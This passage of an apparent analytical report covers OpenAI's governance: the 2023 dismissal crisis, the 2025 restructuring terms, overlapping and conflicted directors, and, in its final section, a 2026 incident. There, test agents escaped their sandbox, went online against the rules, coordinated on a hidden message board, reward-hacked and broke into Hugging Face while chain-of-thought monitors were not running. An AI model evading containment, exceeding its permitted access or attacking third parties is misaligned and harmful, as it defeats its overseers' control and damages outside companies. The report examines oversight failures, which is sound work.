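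This gave staff a strong reason to want the crisis over quickly, and Altman's return was the most obvious way to end it. It is much harder to tell how many signed for that reason. Some were loyal to Altman, and others may have been angry about how the board had acted. Sutskever's motives are also hard to separate. His vested shares, worth about $4 billion, gave him a financial reason to change sides, but he testified that he wasn't worried about losing them and that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

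Some of the 747 employees who signed the letter also probably did not think the directors were wrong. Signing did not commit them to resign. Once 500 colleagues had threatened to leave, anyone who stayed risked ending up at an empty company with worthless shares, so each signature made it easier for others to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned after Altman's return because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

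### Microsoft gave employees somewhere to go

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who sat there. Its influence came from its investment of some $13 billion and from running the cloud computing OpenAI depended on. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported that Microsoft was using its funding and computing power as a bargaining chip. However, the messages from those days that GeekWire describes are mostly about the new subsidiary and the choice of directors, and none contains a threat to cut off OpenAI's computing.

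Microsoft's job offer alone greatly reduced what employees risked by leaving. Ordinarily, employees who quit lose their salaries, their colleagues and their unvested shares. Microsoft offered to keep the team together and estimated that matching their pay and unvested shares would cost roughly $25 billion. It isn't clear how much the signatories knew about those terms, but they knew Microsoft had promised all of them jobs.

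Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement, but he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He testified that hiring them was not his preferred outcome, and that the worst would have been for them to join a competitor. The offer may well have been defensive, but it still made the employees' threat believable.

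Microsoft also helped choose the new directors. When Altman asked on Tuesday whether one candidate would be acceptable, Nadella replied "No". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, rejected another with a "strong strong no". GeekWire called this a "shadow veto". California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman in court about his conditions for returning, which included vetting a new board with Nadella's approval. Altman testified that he had come back at the board's invitation.

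Microsoft had a direct interest in who the directors were because, under the agreement then in force, OpenAI's board could have cut it off from future models by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. But Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted, since Summers joined the board despite Smith's misgivings.

### The board was small and lost its insiders

Several directors had left earlier in 2023, and the rest could not agree on replacements. Toner testified that the board had considered AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. She said he had stalled and contributed significantly to the deadlock. In April 2023, Altman had also suggested that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become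 more active.

The vacancies made the dismissal possible, because four votes would not have been a majority on a board of eight or nine. But they also left few people to defend it. Once Altman and Brockman were gone and Sutskever had changed sides, only three directors still supported the decision. They had a majority of three to one and could legally have carried on, but they had no one inside the company to argue their case, because Sutskever was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who worked there.

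They had expected Murati to do some of this. According to Toner, Murati told the board that she would serve as interim chief executive only if it could "legitimize" its decision, but Toner thought Murati's own support would make it legitimate. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati refused to put her name to the board's Sunday statement, and that night she and Altman texted about her having rehired him.

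According to a copy of the employees' letter described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the other executives recommended that the whole board resign. Sutskever testified that they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. She later said that a company lawyer had also told her she would breach her fiduciary duty if she didn't resign immediately.

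The lawyer's argument would have been stronger at an ordinary company. In principle, a charity's board can decide that giving up a business serves its mission better than keeping it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would be right, but he was sure this was not such a case. Toner's position had a problem, because the work would probably have continued at Microsoft, where shareholders elect the board and no nonprofit could have intervened. Letting OpenAI collapse would have ended the board's control over the technology without making anybody more careful with it.

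### What secrecy cost the directors

With no votes to spare, the directors had good reason to hide their plan from Altman, who had already suggested removing D'Angelo in April.

But a day later, the directors needed the support of everyone they had kept the decision from. Murati had less than 24 hours to prepare. Nadella had minutes, and by early Saturday he was texting Altman that he had an idea. Staff learned of the dismissal from a public announcement and a meeting two hours later. Directors who dismiss a chief executive without consulting these groups have to persuade them afterwards, when the dismissed executive is free to make his own case to them.

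The directors could have prepared more in some ways with little added risk. They could have used Sutskever's memo to write a longer statement, with two or three examples that did not identify Murati, and decided in advance what to tell Microsoft on Friday afternoon. Finding an outside interim chief executive beforehand would have meant trusting at least one more person, but it might have kept OpenAI from having three chief executives in three days.

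Asking Murati earlier whether she would publicly defend the dismissal would have been riskier, because she might have told Altman or refused. But a refusal would have been useful to the directors, since their plan depended on her and, by her own later account, she wanted Altman to stay. The directors also don't seem to have expected much resistance from employees. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected them "to feel strongly either way".

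### Could a different board have held out?

After their defeat, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as quoted by Hetzner. The best evidence for this view is that the directors lost even though they kept their legal majority and the formal authority to keep Altman out. Employees and investors could take their labor and money elsewhere, and Microsoft needed only about a day to prepare a place for the staff.

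The employees' letter counts somewhat against their conclusion. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports that the signatories accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission and of lacking "the competence to oversee OpenAI". They did not ask the company to drop that mission or its nonprofit. Mobile World Live reported that they also asked for two new independent directors, Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd. Employees who wanted to protect their shares might have written the same letter to sound principled. Still, nobody knows how the staff would have responded to a board that they trusted and that had explained itself.

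A more experienced board could have avoided several errors, including the vague announcement, the last-minute approach to Murati and the failure to give Nadella clear answers. But better preparation would not have changed Microsoft's interests or the value of the employees' shares, and it might have given Altman's allies time to act before the vote.

Others thought the dismissal was a mistake. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about the risks of advanced AI. Toner replied that the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI, not slow it down. Stronger evidence of a mistake is that Sutskever and Murati, who had provided most of the case against Altman, both called for his return, and that the later outside review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

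However, neither Sutskever nor Murati withdrew the substance of their complaints. Sutskever said he changed sides to save the company, and Murati testified that some of the problems with Altman continued after he returned. McCauley confirmed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the board's decision. In one, she said, Altman falsely claimed she thought Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley would know whether she had said this, so her testimony supports a claim that had previously come mainly from Toner. If these accounts are right, the directors had reasonable grounds to dismiss Altman, but it may have been unwise to do so before they had a way to make the decision last.

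The board probably lost so quickly and decisively because of its own errors, which did so much damage because it depended on Microsoft and the staff. Directors of an ordinary company can usually count on some support from the shareholders who elected them. OpenAI's investors and employees had no vote on its board, so they had less reason to accept a decision they disliked and didn't understand. The directors needed to convince only enough of the 770 employees to keep the company running, and they needed an interim chief executive who was willing to ask them to stay.

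## Who controls OpenAI since 2025, and how independent are its directors?

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI PBC, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so most of the people meant to oversee the company also direct it. Several of them run or own shares in businesses that deal with OpenAI.

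This arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Their conditions appear in California's memorandum with OpenAI and a statement from Delaware. This report calls the two documents "the 2025 agreements".

### Where the conditions came from

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024. At the time, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped that plan the next year after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

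The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains about 20 commitments, most of which Delaware also secured. It has no end date, and OpenAI can't leave it without California's consent. Any dispute between OpenAI and California goes to a court in San Francisco.

The attorneys general depended on OpenAI for information, much as a part-time director depends on management. According to the memorandum, California's office was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had told it. Delaware hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, who could check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price but were less able to check how the company made safety decisions. To protect itself, California made its promise not to object conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

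### What the Foundation can decide

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that had opposed the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that the right to remove directors is not exclusive. Someone else might therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep, though only the Foundation could appoint a successor.

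In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated. The Foundation's power over the board stayed the same.

The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
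- issue more Class N shares
- create most other kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up its Class N shares. The Foundation would have to notify California at least 21 days before agreeing to any change of control. This would give the attorney general time to go to court but no right to veto the change.

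The PBC's directors have the usual duty to balance profit and mission, except on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission. The memorandum expressly rules out considering the "pecuniary interests of stockholders" on these issues. Not For Private Gain considers this the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

The rule is also hard to apply, because OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety or security issue. A decision to release a model that failed a test surely counts. But the directors might also have to approve a budget that gives testers less computing power, or a launch date that leaves testers only a week. If the directors treat these as business decisions, they are allowed to consider profit. Not For Private Gain has asked, for example, whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

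Even where the rule clearly applies, the mission leaves directors a lot of freedom. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes very similar promises by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit humanity. A director could honestly believe that humanity will benefit from getting a new model sooner, or that OpenAI can't carry out its mission without the revenue. Violations are also difficult to prove because the rule forbids a motive.

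The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. California is entitled to a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it.

### What the Foundation has a right to know

The California Attorney General's memorandum is much less specific about information. Its clearest provision concerns the chair of the SSC, who cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all of the PBC's board and committee meetings. The chair also receives everything the board regularly receives, plus any other safety and security information sent to it.

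The chair's right to hear what the PBC's board hears partly closes a gap in Delaware law, which apparently doesn't let someone who sits only on the Foundation's board demand the PBC's records. But the right extends no further, so if the chief executive never tells the PBC's board about a failed safety test, this provision doesn't entitle the chair to learn of it.

The clause on support may be more useful. It requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So the board could presumably ask for an engineer to repeat a safety test and report directly to the SSC, though the engineer would still work for the PBC and a board member would have to think of asking.

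The table sorts the main terms into powers to decide and rights to know.

| Who | What they can decide | What they have a right to know |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's board | Who directs the PBC, and whether certain major changes go ahead | Whatever it reasonably needs from the PBC's staff, research and models |
| SSC | Whether a release must stop or needs more safeguards | It may "oversee and review" safety practices, but the memorandum names no report that it must receive |
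| SSC's chair | Only what any member of the SSC and the Foundation's board can | What the PBC's board regularly receives, and any safety information that board gets |
| Attorneys general | Whether to go to court | 21 days' notice of certain changes, with all material facts, and regular meetings |
| The public | Nothing | An annual report on the PBC's progress toward its mission |

The memorandum does not require management to tell the SSC about a failed test or a security incident, let alone within a fixed time. The committee may have its own rule requiring this, but OpenAI has not released the September 2024 resolution in which the Foundation's board set out the committee's authority.

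Senior PBC managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI helps set the agenda for these meetings.

### Who sits on the two boards

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, also sat on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. The next table lists the members after these changes, with business ties raised by Not For Private Gain and the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal.

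| Director | Other role | Boards | Business ties critics cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Chief executive of Sierra | Both | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Both | Owns stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Both | Quora's service Poe is a major OpenAI customer; owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras |
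| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Investor at Global Infrastructure Partners | Both | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data center fund |
| David Vélez | Head of Nubank | Both | Nubank is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | Both | BNY is an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Both | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Both | None listed |
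| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Both | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Foundation only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Foundation only | None listed, but joined after Not For Private Gain's review |

Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine directors to win a vote on the Foundation's board. The SSC may have a similar balance. According to OpenAI, its members included Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman when Kolter joined in August 2024. All four now sit on the PBC's board.

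Christiano worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests. He was one of the safety researchers OpenAI's board considered as a director before it dismissed Altman in 2023. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he became a director of the Foundation, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards, but the announcement is the better source.

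It is less clear whether Christiano has kept his government job. The Foundation's announcement describes his role at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, in the present tense, while Axios wrote that he "served" there. If he still works there, he helps oversee one AI developer while advising a government body that works on standards for all of them. That would be a different kind of conflict from owning shares, though the job could also make him better informed.

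Christiano's published views don't suggest that he will simply defer to management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is sensible, since outsiders can't see what he does on the committee.

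His appointment came about six weeks before a deadline in the 2025 agreements, which required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's summary requires two such directors, including the SSC's chair, while California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, where NFP means the nonprofit. OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that a director would leave the PBC's board, but none did.

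Christiano satisfies California's condition if "current" means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. With Christiano added, nine of the eleven directors, or 82%, sit on both boards. If one of the nine had also stepped down from the PBC, the overlap would be eight of eleven, or 73%.

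### How much do the business ties matter?

OpenAI profiles Nubank and BNY on its own website, which is good evidence of the customer ties. Altman has the largest financial interests. The *OpenAI Report Card*, citing press reports and filings from Elon Musk's lawsuit, puts his personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a fusion energy company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.

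About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all owned shares at the time. The *Report Card* describes this and the other ties as "a pattern of self-dealing". The shareholdings alone can't support that charge, which depends on who negotiated and approved the contract. A director who discloses a stake and stays out of the decision has handled the conflict in the usual way. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

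OpenAI considers its outside directors independent. Before Vélez, Vince and Christiano joined, its website described every director except Altman as independent. The 2025 agreements require a conflict-of-interest policy and three PBC committees, for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, made up entirely of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed or of who sat on them, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its policy. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the policy deals well with all of these conflicts.

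A tie also matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose the SSC wants to delay a new model for three months. Sierra might lose sales if it has to build on an older model, so Taylor would have a reason to object. BNY, a large bank, could easily wait and might prefer a model that had been tested more. The Cerebras shareholders would have little at stake in a single delay but would benefit if OpenAI kept buying more computing power. Customers can also be a useful source of information, because they see how the models behave in everyday use without relying on OpenAI's managers.

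The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI, even if none of its directors does. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025. If halting a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation's shares would lose $1.4 billion, or about 34 times its grants for the year. Even a director who cared only about the mission might hesitate to halt the model, because that money could pay for medical research.

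### Counting the independent directors

The 2025 agreements require a majority of the PBC's board, at least five of its nine members, to be independent. Whether OpenAI meets this requirement depends on how "independent" is defined.

| Test of independence | Foundation's board (11 directors) | PBC's board (9 directors) |
|---|---|---|
| Not an employee or manager of OpenAI | 10 | 8 |
| No business tie on Not For Private Gain's list | 5 | 3 |
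| Does not sit on both boards | 2 | 0 |

The memorandum's definition of independence falls between the first two tests. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, and must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* drew attention to this wording, which lets the board decide whether its own members are independent. Boards commonly do this, but OpenAI has not published the standard it applies.

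Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman are the three PBC directors with no tie on Not For Private Gain's list. Vélez and Vince also qualify as independent if the board decides that running a company that is an OpenAI customer doesn't compromise a director's judgment. The board would then have five independent directors, exactly the required majority, even if Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi don't qualify. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" on this condition, and much of the disagreement depends on how much weight one gives these two customer relationships.

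Stock exchanges' independence rules are generally lenient toward directors who work for a company's customers. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, such a director automatically fails to qualify as independent only if the customer's payments exceed $1 million or 2% of the customer's own revenue, whichever is greater. A bank with revenue of $20 billion could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year and its chief executive could still pass this test as an OpenAI director, although the board would also have to consider the relationship as a whole.

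Under both these rules and the memorandum's definition, a director who sits on both boards can still count as independent. The criteria concern ties to the company's management and business, but the critics mainly worry that the same people sit on the overseeing board and the board it is meant to oversee.

### The case for sharing directors, and the case against

OpenAI says the Foundation and the PBC share directors to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because the overlap preserves part of the old structure, in which a single nonprofit board governed the whole enterprise. The nine shared directors attend the PBC's meetings, see its papers and can demand almost any of its records under Delaware law. If the Foundation had an entirely separate board, its members would have much weaker rights and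 would get most of their information second-hand.

Shared directors can also act faster. If they learn that a model has a dangerous flaw, they can discuss it at once as directors of the PBC, whereas a separate Foundation board might first need a briefing and then have to persuade or replace the PBC's directors. Shared directors also keep their duty to the nonprofit's mission when they act for the PBC. A separate PBC board would owe no duty to the Foundation's beneficiaries, though it would still have to put the mission first on safety issues.

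The conflict of loyalties is therefore smallest on safety issues, where directors must consider only the mission on both boards. It is greater when the boards decide whether something counts as a safety issue, and when they decide about money, for example how much free support the Foundation should get or whether to sell part of the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the Foundation's board as "overwhelmingly conflicted" without drawing this distinction.

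But the overlap weakens several of the Foundation's formal powers. The Foundation can remove the PBC's directors, but nine of its own eleven directors would be voting on whether to remove themselves or close colleagues. The Foundation must also approve changes to the PBC's governance guidelines, but this second vote is of little use as a check because most of the people casting it have already voted on the changes as PBC directors.

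Because nine people sit on both boards, the Foundation also lacks a separate source of information. If Altman tells the PBC's board that a model is safe, the same nine people bring that assurance to the Foundation's meetings. Of the Foundation's directors, only Kolter and Christiano haven't helped run the company, and they too get much of their information from the PBC. The 2025 agreements require shared directors to take annual training in their duties to each board, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer gives that training, with outside lawyers.

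The nonprofit also seems to depend on the PBC for legal work. A lawyer at OpenAI's operating company signed California's memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. This could matter a lot if a Foundation director wanted to overrule the company, because the director would need legal advice from someone who didn't work for the company.

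Some overlap is probably useful, but OpenAI could keep most of the benefits of shared knowledge with far fewer than nine shared directors. Among Danish foundation-owned companies, profits were highest where no more than a quarter of the foundation's board was shared, which for OpenAI would mean two directors. This would work better if the other directors had a right to the PBC's safety records. Only the SSC's chair now has such a right, and it covers only some of the records.

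### What the critics found after a year

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 was arguably one example. Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally requested delays to two model releases, which is better evidence that the control is real.

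In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain rated 20 of OpenAI's commitments individually. It opposes the restructuring, so these are a critic's ratings, but it gave OpenAI credit where it thought OpenAI deserved it.

| Rating | Number of commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Foundation keeps its Class N shares; SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | SSC's chair can observe PBC meetings; regular meetings with attorneys general |
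| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule; support for the Foundation; independent majority |
| Uncertain | 1 | Governance policies and independent committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second Foundation-only director; annual report |

"Presumed compliant" generally means that Not For Private Gain found no sign of a breach but could not confirm compliance. It found clear compliance with only five commitments. Four are fairly easy to check from outside, such as keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California and its charter on its website. The fifth is the SSC's power to halt releases, for which Not For Private Gain relied on Kolter's testimony. The public might never have heard of the two formal delays if Musk had not sued.

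The rating on the mission-only rule rests on weaker evidence. It is based on OpenAI's safety incidents of 2026, mainly one in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This shows that OpenAI's precautions failed, but not that its directors put profit ahead of the mission, since they may not have known enough to make any decision.

Not For Private Gain also raised concerns about how the board's chair described the nonprofit. At Musk's trial, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. A lawyer had asked him about staff for safety research, so he may have meant only that scientists work at the PBC. Still, the description is odd because the nonprofit has a committee that can overrule the PBC on safety.

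The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also said the company had "quietly dropped" safety from its mission during the restructuring. That criticism fits the shorter wording on OpenAI's tax form, but the wording probably didn't change what directors must do. The memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice described that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

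### The annual report and the share listing

OpenAI PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's PBC law requires. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around late October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December. The Foundation's finances became public around then through a tax filing, which serves a different purpose from the progress report.

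The report could answer many of the open questions about the board. Not For Private Gain calls for it to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC has used its powers, how the committee heard about incidents, and which directors the board considers independent. The memorandum requires only that reports "demonstrate" progress, which a company could do by listing its achievements.

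OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and its chief financial officer told employees in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the new shareholders could not vote on directors unless the Foundation agreed to let them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a listing.

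If OpenAI listed its shares, it would have to disclose much more, including which directors its board considers independent and significant transactions in which directors or executives have an interest. Investors and the public would then learn more about deals like the one with Cerebras. Shareholders could also sue more easily over how the directors balance profit and mission, because they would need a much smaller stake.

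American stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one shareholder holds more than half the votes for the board. If OpenAI went public, it would probably qualify for this exemption because of the Foundation's Class N shares. The 2025 agreements would still require an independent majority, but the attorneys general would enforce that requirement instead of the exchange. Delaware's 2025 law would also make the board's findings of independence harder to challenge in disputes over particular deals, so how OpenAI's board judges its own members would matter even more.

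## Did OpenAI's safety committee learn what it needed in 2026?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems and said it was briefing the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Staff had seen the first signs of trouble eight weeks earlier. Nothing public shows whether the committee heard about those signs. According to OpenAI's account, however, some of the information never reached the managers who would have had to pass it on.

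### The committee's record before the incident

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman among the members. Altman left that September, and Zico Kolter became chair.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy for handling severe risks from its models. Under this policy, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees that decision. The committee therefore sees a model after managers have formed a view of it, and probably works mostly from evidence they chose. The framework dates from April 2025 and, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, doesn't mention the SSC's power under the 2025 agreements to halt a release.

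In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking questions or wanting more data before a final review, and that the company did not push back. The informal delays may be the better evidence that the committee does its job, because they mean members noticed gaps in what they had received and waited for answers.

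In his published remarks, Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. His description could fit anything from a three-day wait for a missing chart to a three-month wait over a dangerous capability. It is also unclear whether either formal request came after the October 2025 restructuring.

The process also focuses on models that OpenAI plans to release. The model behind most of the trouble in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee's power to halt releases was of little use. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its highest risk level, Critical. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated one level lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU law,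 covers internal models only in some cases.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another, but they found ways to get online and leave each other messages on an improvised message board. Between July 11 and 13, agents looking for answers to the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 agents were communicating, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

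The table follows OpenAI's technical report on the incident and a shorter summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | On-call responders |
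| July 5 | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Staff running the tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | The public |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
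| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | Responders, who were reporting to executives |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public and the SSC |

The first observation came about six weeks before the break-in, the June alert two weeks before, and the July 5 response six days before. Some summaries merge these events. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. According to OpenAI's report, the decision to let a test continue came in late June, when different people were responding.

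On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The attack had ended four days earlier, and OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. Not For Private Gain stresses that OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

### Where the news stopped

Some people who saw the early signals did not understand how serious they were. On June 27 the responders knew that agents were using a message board and moving around the network, yet the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. This may be partly because staff were used to seeing models cheat. OpenAI says that all leading models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents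 have been happening for a while".

Information also failed to reach the leaders of the July 5 response. OpenAI says they did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Its summary attributes this to the late-May observations not reaching them. But according to the technical report, on-call responders had also identified the message board eight days before that response, so the company missed two chances to tell those leaders.

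This affected the repair. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the crashed service, which happened to erase the message board, and closed the weaknesses it knew about. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were online again. If leaders had known that the agents were cooperating, they might have kept the tests off for longer, though they might also have trusted the repair.

A different failure would be for managers to learn of a danger and not tell the board. OpenAI's former directors alleged something close to this about Altman in 2023, but the public record doesn't establish that it happened in 2026. The July 5 discovery is the best reason to ask whether it did. By then, some of OpenAI's leaders knew that someone had taken control of an internal system during a test, but it isn't known whether anyone told the SSC before the tests resumed two days later.

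Some of the evidence did not reach anyone at the time because OpenAI wasn't collecting it. The company already used automated monitors to read many models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it did not run them on the tests in question. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even a director who knew nothing about message boards could have asked which tests were running without monitors.

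### A warning that did reach executives

The New York Times reported on September 29 that two employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

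This concerned how tests were monitored in general, so it does not contradict OpenAI's account of who knew about the message board. But it does make it harder to blame the incident entirely on news not getting past junior staff. If the report is right, executives knew that employees considered the monitoring inadequate, and they cited the release schedule as a reason to continue. The 2025 agreements forbid the PBC's directors from considering investors' interests on safety issues, but the decision to continue apparently never came before them.

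Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many everyday security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. This comes from 凤凰网's Chinese account of the article, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Altman is the only OpenAI executive on either board. If he was not following security closely, the directors could have questioned him at every meeting without learning of the employees' warning.

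Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. Liability for the July incident would be hard to prove under Delaware's oversight duty, because nothing public shows what the directors had heard by then. If something similar happened again, the directors would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

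### When the committee was told

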